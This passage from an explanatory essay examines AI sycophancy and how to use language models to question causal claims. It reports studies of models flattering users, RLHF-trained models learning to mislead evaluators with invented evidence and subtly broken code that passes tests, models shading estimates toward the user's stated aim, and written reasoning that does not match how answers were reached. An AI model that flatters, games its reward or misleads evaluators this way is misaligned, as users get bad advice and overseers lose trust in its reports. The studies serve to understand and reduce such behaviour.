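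*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants preferred a chatbot that validated them, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

The study that covered the widest range of decisions found no demand for more sycophancy than models already have. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,510 people each made ten decisions, most for real money, and discussed some of them with a chatbot beforehand. They could ask for the same chatbot again or a different one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual reduced the share who wanted it again by 1.5 percentage points, and participants found it slightly less useful and less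 enjoyable.

These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Users marked down chatbots that agreed less than ordinary ones do, but neither Naveed and Fain nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rewarded extra agreement. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as users want. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models. Every model, on average, raised more points in favour of the user's inclination than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant upward trend after 2024.

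### Users with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann also provide the best evidence that sycophancy may do less harm than expected. Their participants first stated which way they were leaning, such as towards putting more money in a fund or in a savings account. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If participants had taken this advice at face value, those with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart than those who had no chat.

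They ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted the opposite. The chat also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations were supportive, removed nearly all of the convergence but did not drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect and allow for a chatbot's flattery, so they still take in the useful information. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which would make sense if experience teaches users to discount flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users likewise came to see its praise as meaningless, though others valued it.

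The experiment does not show that people who lose money on bad advice learn to ignore it. The chatbot's effect did not change noticeably over the ten tasks, and frequent users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to past losses. The investor would also find it hard to learn from losses, because next year's sales will depend on the weather, interest rates and competitors as well as on any effect of late payment, and they couldn't tell from one bad investment which part of the advice was wrong.

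The tasks also differ from the investor's question in how much reliable information the chatbot has. It can explain how to calculate a tax bill or point out that a lottery is risky, and this information helps even if the chatbot presents it selectively. It has much less reliable information about whether late payment lowers a retailer's sales, so there is less to outweigh the flattery.

### Training on approval

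OpenAI has described a case where training on users' approval probably went wrong. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

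The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had earlier admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

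OpenAI also relied too heavily on user approval when it tested the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Several changes went out together, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data.

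An earlier experiment better isolates the effect of training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings, usually through a second model that has learned to predict them. Human evaluators had a few minutes to judge each answer. The share of answers they approved was 6 to 14 percentage points higher after training, although the models were hardly more accurate.

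The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle causal fallacies. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators usually tried. Both models are small and old by now, but they learned this behavior from the reward alone, without any instruction to mislead.

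Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically why this happens. In the standard idealised description, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If every answer that proposes a link earns one reward and every other answer earns another, the result resembles the odds rule:

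new odds of proposing a link = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

Suppose the rewards are the approval rates from the invented example, 0.7 for a link and 0.3 for none, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of proposing a link by e², or about 7.4, whether or not the links are real. A model that proposed a link half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterwards, or 98% if β were 10.

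The same formula shows why a model can be reliable on familiar facts and still give in on harder questions. If the model initially has a 0.1% chance of agreeing that Lyon is the capital of France, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that chance to only 0.7%. Training has the most effect where the model could easily have answered either way, as with most questions about hidden causes.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether actual reward models, which predict human ratings, favour agreement. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

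Ratings therefore favoured the truth more often than not when the truth was a known fact. They are likely to do so less often for a question like the one about late payments, where raters can't look up the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because that person's misconception then affects both.

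Sycophancy has causes other than approval. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may also take a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, or continue a conversation in the direction it was already going. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to the reading questions before the model had any training on approval. Removing users' ratings from training would therefore reduce the problem but not end it.

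### Rewarding what turns out to be true

The obvious alternative is to reward correct answers. Wen and colleagues tried this on the same two tasks, rewarding the model for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had after training on approval.

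As a side effect, the model's explanations on the reading questions became unconvincing, because it earned nothing for explaining well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. Unconvincing explanations might annoy users, but being unsure is better than being confidently wrong. The evaluators judged only 160 questions from each task, and the researchers already knew the correct answers, so this is limited evidence for questions whose answers arrive a year later.

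Rewarding accuracy alone would favour a model that never finds a link. In the invented example, the model that always answers "no link" is right 97 times and the selective model only 91 times. A better reward would give more weight to finding real links. If a model gained 10 points for each real link, lost 1 for each false one and got nothing for "no link", the selective model would score 12 (2 × 10 − 8), the model that always answers "no link" would score 0, and the model that always proposes a link would score −67 or lower. Developers could instead ask for the probability that a link is real and base the reward on a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

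A more fundamental difficulty is that a resolved forecast usually tests only prediction, not causation. If late payment is only a warning sign of weak demand, a model that used it to predict poor sales would still be rewarded, and might keep describing it as a cause. To reward causal insight, developers would need to know what happened when somebody changed the supposed cause, for example when some retailers began paying sooner for reasons unrelated to demand. Such cases are scarce, but a few of them would be a better basis for rewards than many thumbs-up ratings.

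Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the ratings in place and subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not tested whether the penalty preserves the benefits of training. Using it also requires developers to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Developers can check a belief about a capital city, but they can't apply the penalty to the supplier story until somebody has established whether it is true.

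### What the user can change

Users cannot retrain a model, but they can stop it from choosing evidence to suit their idea. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, the best results came from a list prepared without regard to the participant's guess. The investor could similarly pick every fourth retailer from an alphabetical list and ask what happened to each, without mentioning late payment. Checking that each example is true is not enough, because Chandra and colleagues' chatbot misled its users with true facts.

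Instructions also help. When Naveed and Fain told the model to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, its accuracy under repeated pressure rose from 59.6% to 81.9%. Its agreement with users' views on the survey questions fell from 71.7% to 54.8%, close to neutral.

The instruction made the model less easily swayed by users but did not add to its knowledge. The model scored about the same with and without the instruction on a test of general knowledge in which no user expressed a view. The instruction also did not remove sycophancy altogether. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 65.2% of comparisons that were not ties, down from 94.7% without the instruction. If the model has no real evidence about suppliers, an instruction to be accurate should make it say so more often,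 but cannot supply the evidence.

Lower user ratings are a poor reason to avoid the accuracy-first version. When a separate group of 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails, the finished emails did not differ noticeably in quality. Naveed and Fain changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone more than its honesty. A developer might be able to keep the accuracy and improve the tone, though nobody has shown this with Naveed and Fain's model.

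Developers' published rules for their models can support such instructions, but publishing rules does not ensure that models follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that it also needed to test whether a model met its stated goals. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial liked the model.

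Meanwhile, the investor has gone back to the model and asked for retailers that suffered after paying late. It lists six real examples. Like the pattern in the accounts, such examples would turn up whether late payment lowered sales or weak demand caused both, so they don't change the odds between those explanations. The investor's pleasure at seeing the list isn't evidence either, so the probability that the claim is true is still 4.4%.

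## Questioning the explanation before testing it

Before paying for better data, the investor could spend an hour questioning the claim, which may show that it isn't worth testing. The investor can run seven checks using only a model, a search engine and the company reports already on hand. None can prove that late payment lowers sales, and they can mislead because most rely on a model's answers.

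### A claim that could fail

As stated, the late-payment claim could fit almost any result. A fall in a late payer's sales would seem to confirm it, and a rise might be explained by patient suppliers. The investor should therefore ask the model, "What would next year's accounts have to show for you to give up this claim?"

A useful answer gives the size of the effect, a period and a comparison. For example, the model might predict that a retailer that takes 15 days longer to pay its suppliers will sell at least 2% less over the following year than if it had kept paying on time. It would count against the claim if late payers sold as much as similar retailers that paid on time. Passing this check shows only that the claim is definite enough to test. Numbers like "15 days" and "2%" can mislead because they look like measurements even if they are made up.

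Users have to ask for this, because models tend to look for confirmation. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the model proposes sequences and learns whether each one fits a hidden rule. Every model mostly proposed sequences that fitted its current guess, and such sequences cannot show that a guess is too narrow.

Two instructions from psychology experiments raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason before they answer. One was to pick a feature of the model's last sequence and try the opposite. The other was to describe two rules, one for the sequences that fitted and one for those that didn't. But asking for two rules lowered the success rate of three of the five models that answered without reasoning.

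### Explaining the opposite

Next, the investor opens a new conversation and asks, "Suppose retailers that paid their suppliers late sold more the following year. Why might that be?" The model might answer that large retailers can pay late because suppliers can't risk losing them, and that the same strength brings in customers. The claim passes if this explanation is clearly weaker than the one about empty shelves. If the two are equally convincing, the link may still be real, but the first explanation is no longer evidence for it.

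The investor needs this check because people can keep believing an explanation after they learn that the evidence for it was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not. In half of the descriptions the successful one preferred risky choices, and in the other half he preferred cautious ones. The students explained the link between risk preference and success in writing, and most of them then learned that the researchers had invented it. Those who had explained why risk-takers succeed still expected successful firefighters to make risky choices 36 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Those who had explained the reverse expected almost no difference.

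*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found in two experiments that getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Even so, reading both explanations may not make the investor neutral. In another firefighter experiment, reported in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, people wrote explanations for both theories but still thought of arguments more readily for the one their original cases had suggested. It would be better to give both explanations to the wholesaler's credit manager without saying which came first.

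The conversation has to be new because, if earlier messages show what answer the user wants, the model may lean towards it, even when it has data. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models simulated records in which hospital mergers had raised prices by about 4% on average by the end of the period. Some prompts asked the model to determine the effect. Others began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger". Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the wording was neutral, but they reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show no increase. The pattern was much the same when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

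"I want to show" can be read as a request to argue one side, so the models may have been following that request rather than making a reasoning error. Allen and Peterson reply that an analyst given such a request could change the presentation but should not change the estimate. Either way, the investor gets a more useful answer by not mentioning hopes or holdings.

### Rival causes and the order of events

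The third check is to ask: "What else could explain why late payers sold less the next year, including coincidence, and what would each explanation lead us to find that the others wouldn't?" A good answer might look like this:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Suppliers hold back stock | Stock runs down before sales fall, mostly in goods from unpaid suppliers |
| Demand is weak in some regions | Unsold stock builds up, and prompt payers in the same regions also lose sales |
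| Falling sales make retailers pay late | Sales start to fall before payments slow down |
| Press coverage shaped the list | The pattern disappears among retailers that reporters ignored |
| Coincidence | The pattern disappears in other years |

The claim passes if it predicts something that the rival explanations don't, and if nothing the investor already knows favours one of them. But a tidy list of rivals can look complete when it isn't. If the real cause is a competitor's new delivery service and the model didn't list it, the supplier explanation may pass because it was compared only with other wrong explanations.

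The question mentions coincidence because models seldom suggest that there is no effect. The best evidence comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that researchers post online themselves) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, leaving out the paper's hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed their own. Bao and colleagues counted how often the scientists and the models proposed a substantive null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect is absent.

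The human authors proposed a null in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed a null, no model did. The authors may have had early results that pointed to a null, which the models lacked. But giving the models more of the paper, or letting them search the web, did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose nulls because scientists rarely publish them. The investor started from a 97% chance that the claim was false, so "no effect" belongs on the list whether or not the model proposes it.

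Letting the model decide which rival is strongest is also unwise. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) had 21 models write factors that would strengthen or weaken a causal claim, in order of strength, and then rank the same factors again. GPT-4o nearly always ranked the strengthening factors above the weakening ones, but within each group its ranking correlated only weakly with its original order (0.32 and 0.23). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

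The fourth check is to ask, "In which month did each retailer start to pay late, and in which month did its sales start to fall?" Annual accounts don't show this, but half-year reports and trading updates sometimes do. If sales fell first at most of the late payers, the claim has probably reversed cause and effect, and the investor can stop checking.

If late payment came first, the claim passes, but this rules out only the simplest kind of reverse causation. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Similarly, a finance director who sees orders weakening may delay payments months before the published sales figures fall. The investor should look up the dates rather than ask the model to guess them. Models can use timing when they have it. GPT-5.2, for example, sharply lowered its rating of a suspicious connection after the timing counted against that connection.

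### Changing the names

The fifth check is to repeat the question with letters in place of the familiar words: "Among forty firms, those with high A in one year tended to have low B in the next. Does A lower B?" The correct answer is that this pattern isn't enough to tell. A model that answers yes is treating any such pattern as causal. If it answers yes only when A is "late payment" and B is "sales", it is relying on what its training text said about suppliers and shops.

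Relying on variable names can be reasonable, because they carry real knowledge. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that when models predicted numbers from five examples, correct variable names reduced the average error by about 9 percentage points compared with anonymous ones. But a method can depend on names more than its users realise. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) tested methods that use language models to recover known causal networks. On a medical network called Hepar2, replacing the variable names with those of animals, colours or atoms cut one method's score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.72 to 0.36 and another's from 0.92 to 0.25.

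Those scores may have been high partly because the models had seen the networks before. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) also found that models judged the direction of links better with real names than with anonymous or shuffled ones, but it could not rule out that the models were familiar with the test. Disguising the names may not prevent recognition. An audit in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) rated several well-known networks very easy to identify despite obscured names, and matched the disguised names to the originals. A model might recognize the case behind "forty firms" with late A and low B just as easily.

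A better test is to change the names so that the mechanism no longer works. The investor could ask whether paying auditors late lowers a retailer's sales. Auditors don't supply stock, so the model should reject the idea or give a different reason. If it again explains confidently how late payment drives customers away, it is probably responding to the wording. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept one statement as the explanation of another when the two shared vocabulary or concepts, whether or not a causal link existed. The model may connect "suppliers", "stock" and "sales" for a similar reason, since they presumably appear together in many articles.

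The late-payment claim passes if the model withholds judgement about A and B, rejects the version about auditors and still defends the one about suppliers. This would suggest that the model's answer depends on the proposed mechanism, but would not show that the mechanism operates in these forty companies.

### Asking again and looking it up

For the sixth check, the investor asks the model the original question, "What has everyone missed about these retailers?", in ten new conversations. If late payment comes up only once, the first answer was close to a random draw from many possible stories.

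Semantic entropy measures this variation. The user groups answers that mean the same thing, even if worded differently, and calculates the share p of answers in each group. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 if all ten answers give late payment as the cause, 0.88 if seven give late payment and three give expensive leases, and 3.32 if all ten give different causes. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

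A low value means only that the model's answers are consistent, and consistent answers can still be wrong. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered no 126 times. A user who took the majority answer would have been wrong, and more repetitions would only have made that user more confident. Repeating a question to one model can expose a guess, but not a mistake that recurs across conversations.

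For the seventh check, the investor asks the model for outside research: "Has anyone measured what happens to a retailer's sales when it starts paying suppliers later or sooner? Include studies that found nothing." The most useful study would cover a case where payment times changed for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a new law. The investor should open every paper the model lists, since models sometimes cite work that doesn't exist.

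The claim passes if somebody has confirmed part of the mechanism and no good study contradicts the whole. If several studies have already confirmed all of it, the claim is more likely to be true but less likely to give an advantage. Finding no contrary study is weak reassurance, because researchers often don't publish failed results. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 for statements that something had no effect, relationship or difference. They found no such statements in 74% of the medical papers and 77% of those in social science. These shares had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, and some papers may report null results only in the main text.

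### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some show it to users. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why it would be a mistake for the investor to treat this text as a record of how the model arrived at late payment.

One analogy compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The words on the board are essential because nothing else survives the reset. But the person may do several calculations before writing a word, and may use abbreviations that mean something different to an outsider. A language model likewise produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step starts from the text so far. The text can therefore help produce the answer without describing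 how the model produced it.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer survey questions about housing. When the models gave a reason before choosing, between 20.6% and 35.3% of their choices differed from those they made without giving one. Each answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so some choices would have differed anyway.

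*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models with special training in reasoning depended much more on individual sentences. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school-level maths problems. A strong model may be able to do these without written steps, so the result may not carry over to harder questions.

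The clearest evidence of misleading reasoning comes from models that contradict themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues also asked Gemini whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. It correctly said no 198 times out of 200. In the example they print, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. To justify its wrong "no" to the reversed question, it left out the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to compare them to see the inconsistency.

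They put 4,834 such pairs of questions to 15 models, and counted a pair as contradictory only when the model was much less accurate on one version and its errors followed a general leaning towards yes or no. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at moderate length. In a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, so the innocent explanation, that different wording brings different facts to mind, can't account for all of them. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and those that reason at length mostly did better, so outright contradictions on factual questions are probably rare in current models.

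Causal questions are harder to check, since both sides may have reasonable arguments. The investor can still use the method by asking, in separate conversations, "Did late payment reduce these retailers' sales more than weak demand did?" and "Did weak demand reduce these retailers' sales more than late payment did?" If both answers are yes, the model's reasons don't determine its answer.

Reasoning can also be unsound when the answer is right. On one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent for which an equation had a solution. It tried one set of numbers for the exponent 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every exponent from 2 upwards. The conclusion was correct, but the text contained no such examination. If the investor's model writes that it has considered the alternatives, the investor should check whether the text shows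 that reasoning.

A model's final answer can be less informative than its internal activity. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes cases where the evidence in a prompt contradicted common sense. Researchers could read the direction the evidence supported from the model's internal activity, which ordinary users cannot see, but the model's yes-or-no answer was weak or misleading.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim than for accepting one, as Arcuschin and colleagues also advise. A false fact or a missing step is a reason for doubt even if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025) tested small models on financial data and found that errors in the explanations were related to the accuracy of the answers, factual errors more closely than logical ones. Reasoning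 without visible errors shows only that the model can write a sound argument for its answer.

### A second model as judge

A researcher could hand all of this to another model and ask for a score out of ten. The study of preprints is the largest test of whether such scores mean anything. Bao and colleagues sent each author five model-written hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

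Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web then rated the hypotheses by the same rules. Their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. An investor who received a 7 for the late-payment claim would learn very little, because a bad claim would probably have scored a 6 or 7 too.

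The judges also rated ideas written by models higher than the authors' own hypotheses. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the models' ideas and 6.20 for the authors' hypotheses, and Gemini's were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support this difference. Bao and colleagues warn that when the judge and the writer have learned from similar text, they may agree because they share assumptions.

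Asking the judges which of two hypotheses was better worked slightly better than asking for scores. Their choices matched the scientist's 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but shifted when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. Labels can also sway judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judge models frequently made up reasons to fit them. The paper tested only summaries, but hiding who wrote an explanation is an easy precaution.

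Training on the scientists' ratings gave better results. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model, based on the fairly small Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The judge that searched the web was right 43%, 41% and 55% of the time, though it was tested across all fields. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but this is only a rough comparison because comparing whole papers is a different task.

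However, the study did not test whether the hypotheses were true, so a judge that disagreed with the scientists was not necessarily wrong. The scientists also had biases. They were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the ideas, however highly they rated them. All of the scientists knew that a model had written the hypotheses. A reward model trained on their ratings learns which hypotheses scientists currently find promising. Their approval is better informed than that of ordinary users, but it does not show that a hypothesis is true.

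A second model is more useful for finding particular faults that the investor can check, such as a rival cause the first model missed or a date that doesn't fit. The second model's overall verdict should not change the probability.

### Why seven passes do not count seven times

Suppose 80% of real links and 40% of false ones would pass all seven checks, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Nobody has measured either percentage. Of the 609 proposals with convincing explanations, 27 were real and 582 false, so on average 21.6 real ones and 232.8 false ones would pass. If the late-payment claim passes all seven checks, the probability that it is true rises from 4.4% to 8.5%. If it fails any of them, the probability falls to about 1.5%.

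Giving each check its own ratio of 2 and multiplying the ratios would be a serious mistake. The product of seven such ratios is 128, which would raise the probability from 4.4% to 86% without any new measurement of a retailer's sales.

Multiplying is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that among false links, those that pass one check are no more likely than the rest to pass another, and the same is true among real links. These checks overlap heavily. A false story that sounds like something from a business magazine will seem stronger than its opposite, hold up against the rivals the same model suggests, and come back each time the user repeats the question, all because the story is common in the model's training text.

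The second check should therefore count only for what it adds among claims that have passed the first. Suppose each check alone passes 80% of real links and 40% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the checks were independent, passing both would have a ratio of 4. But if 95% of the real links that pass the first check also pass the second, and 90% of the false ones do too, the second pass has a ratio of only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The ratio for passing both is then about 2.1, hardly more than for passing one.

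Checking the order of events and searching for earlier work overlap least with the other checks, because dates in company reports and other people's measurements don't depend on how persuasive the model's explanation is. An investor with only ten minutes should start with those two.

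## Testing the link when a model chose the analysis

The late-payment claim has passed every check the investor could make without new figures, and its probability is still only 8.5%. To test it on data, the investor could next buy the accounts of several hundred retailers, give them to an AI agent and ask whether late payment lowers sales. How strongly a "yes" would support the claim depends largely on whether the analysis was chosen before or after the results were seen.

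### P-values and the cost of searching

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that late payment makes no difference to sales. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The chance that the claim is true also depends on the base rate and on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

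When there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one test in twenty gives a false positive at the 0.05 threshold. If someone runs 20 independent tests of things that have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

An investor can easily run that many tests without noticing. "Late" could mean 30, 45 or 60 days. The sales figure could be total sales, total sales after inflation or sales per shop. The analysis could cover all years, leave out the pandemic or start after it. It could include all retailers, only food retailers or only non-food retailers. Three options for each of four choices make 81 analyses. Their results are correlated, so the chance of a false positive is lower than the 98% for 81 independent tests, but it is still far above 5%.

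The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, usually 0.05, by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it also misses more real effects. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 40% power at 0.0025.

A more lenient correction limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, and accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold. Suppose the investor tests twenty of the model's proposals, and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.05. Their thresholds are 0.0025,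 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the method accepts three proposals, whereas Bonferroni accepts one. The method is a sensible way to choose which of twenty ideas to study further, but it gives less protection to someone about to bet on a single idea.

Both corrections need a full count of the tests, which even an honest researcher may not know. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that someone who ran only one test can have the same problem if different data would have led them to run a different test. They called this the garden of forking paths.

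### Choosing the analysis first

The surest protection is to choose the analysis before seeing the data. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis, measures and method in advance. The investor could do this privately on one page, stating which retailers to include, how many days count as late, which sales figure to use and what result would count against the claim. An agent can help write the page and the program that runs the analysis. After that, the agent should only run the program. Writing the page first also rules out HARKing, because the hypothesis is written down before there are any results to explain.

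Preregistration protects less well when a language model does the measuring. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives the example of researchers who use a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. If the model is already released, they can keep adjusting its instructions until they get the result they want. The paper's remedy is to register the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. The investor would face the same temptation if he or she used a model to rate how late each retailer pays, based on suppliers' complaints.

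The other protection is to hold back some of the data. An agent could explore half of the retailers freely and choose one analysis, which the investor would then run once on the other half. Trying a second analysis on that other half would make it part of the search too. The study of 280 accounting formulas had no held-back data for its final tests.

Agents tend to read whatever is in their folder, so the held-back half has to be stored somewhere else. A model may also have learned from its training text how particular retailers fared, which would give it part of the answer, so accounts published after its training are safest.

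### From association to cause

None of this rules out weak demand as the common cause. A preregistered test on ten thousand retailers and a test on the held-back half would both find the association with a tiny p-value, whether or not the link is causal.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) say that agents that write software differ from agents that analyse data mainly in how they can test their work. A programming agent can run each version of its program and discard those that fail. An agent with a fixed set of data can produce many analyses without ruling out any explanation, and Fa and Culjak argue that only experiments can rule explanations out.

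In an experiment, a coin toss would decide which retailers had to pay within 30 days. Weak demand and every other characteristic, including those nobody has thought of, would then be about equally common in both groups. A difference in sales could come only from the faster payments or from chance, and the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

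The investor can't run such an experiment, but an outside event, known as a natural experiment, sometimes changes the supposed cause in much the same way. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. They compared the change in employment in New Jersey with the change in Pennsylvania, a method called difference-in-differences.

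Suppose that two years ago a new law required retailers with at least 250 employees to pay suppliers within 30 days, and exempted smaller ones. The investor compares retailers near that size that used to pay late. Sales then rose by 3% at those just above the limit and by 1% at those just below it, so the estimated effect of the law on sales growth is 2 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that without the law, sales would have changed equally in both groups. Nobody can observe that, but the investor can look for signs that it is wrong:

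| Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Sales before the law | Larger retailers were already growing faster |
| Retailers that had always paid within 30 days | The larger ones also pulled ahead, though the law changed nothing for them |
| Income from repairs, which need little stock | It rose as much as sales of goods did |

A negative control is an outcome that the cause should not affect, such as repairs. It works only if the suspected confounder would affect that outcome, and customers with less to spend do put off repairs. The control isn't perfect, because customers who come in for the full shelves may also bring a watch to mend.

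Even a clean natural experiment can give a misleading estimate. Suppliers might have diverted scarce goods from small retailers to the large ones that now paid promptly, in which case the 2 points would exaggerate what retailers would gain if all of them paid sooner. If the same law had also changed sick pay at large companies, the comparison could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of prompt payment.

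The test also needs many more than forty retailers. Suppose the true effect is 2 points and the standard deviation of sales changes across retailers is 10 points. The investor counts only a rise as a success and accepts a 5% false-positive rate. With 20 retailers on each side of the limit, the test has a power of about 16%. To reach 80%, it needs about 310 on each side.

### Asking an agent for one compelling finding

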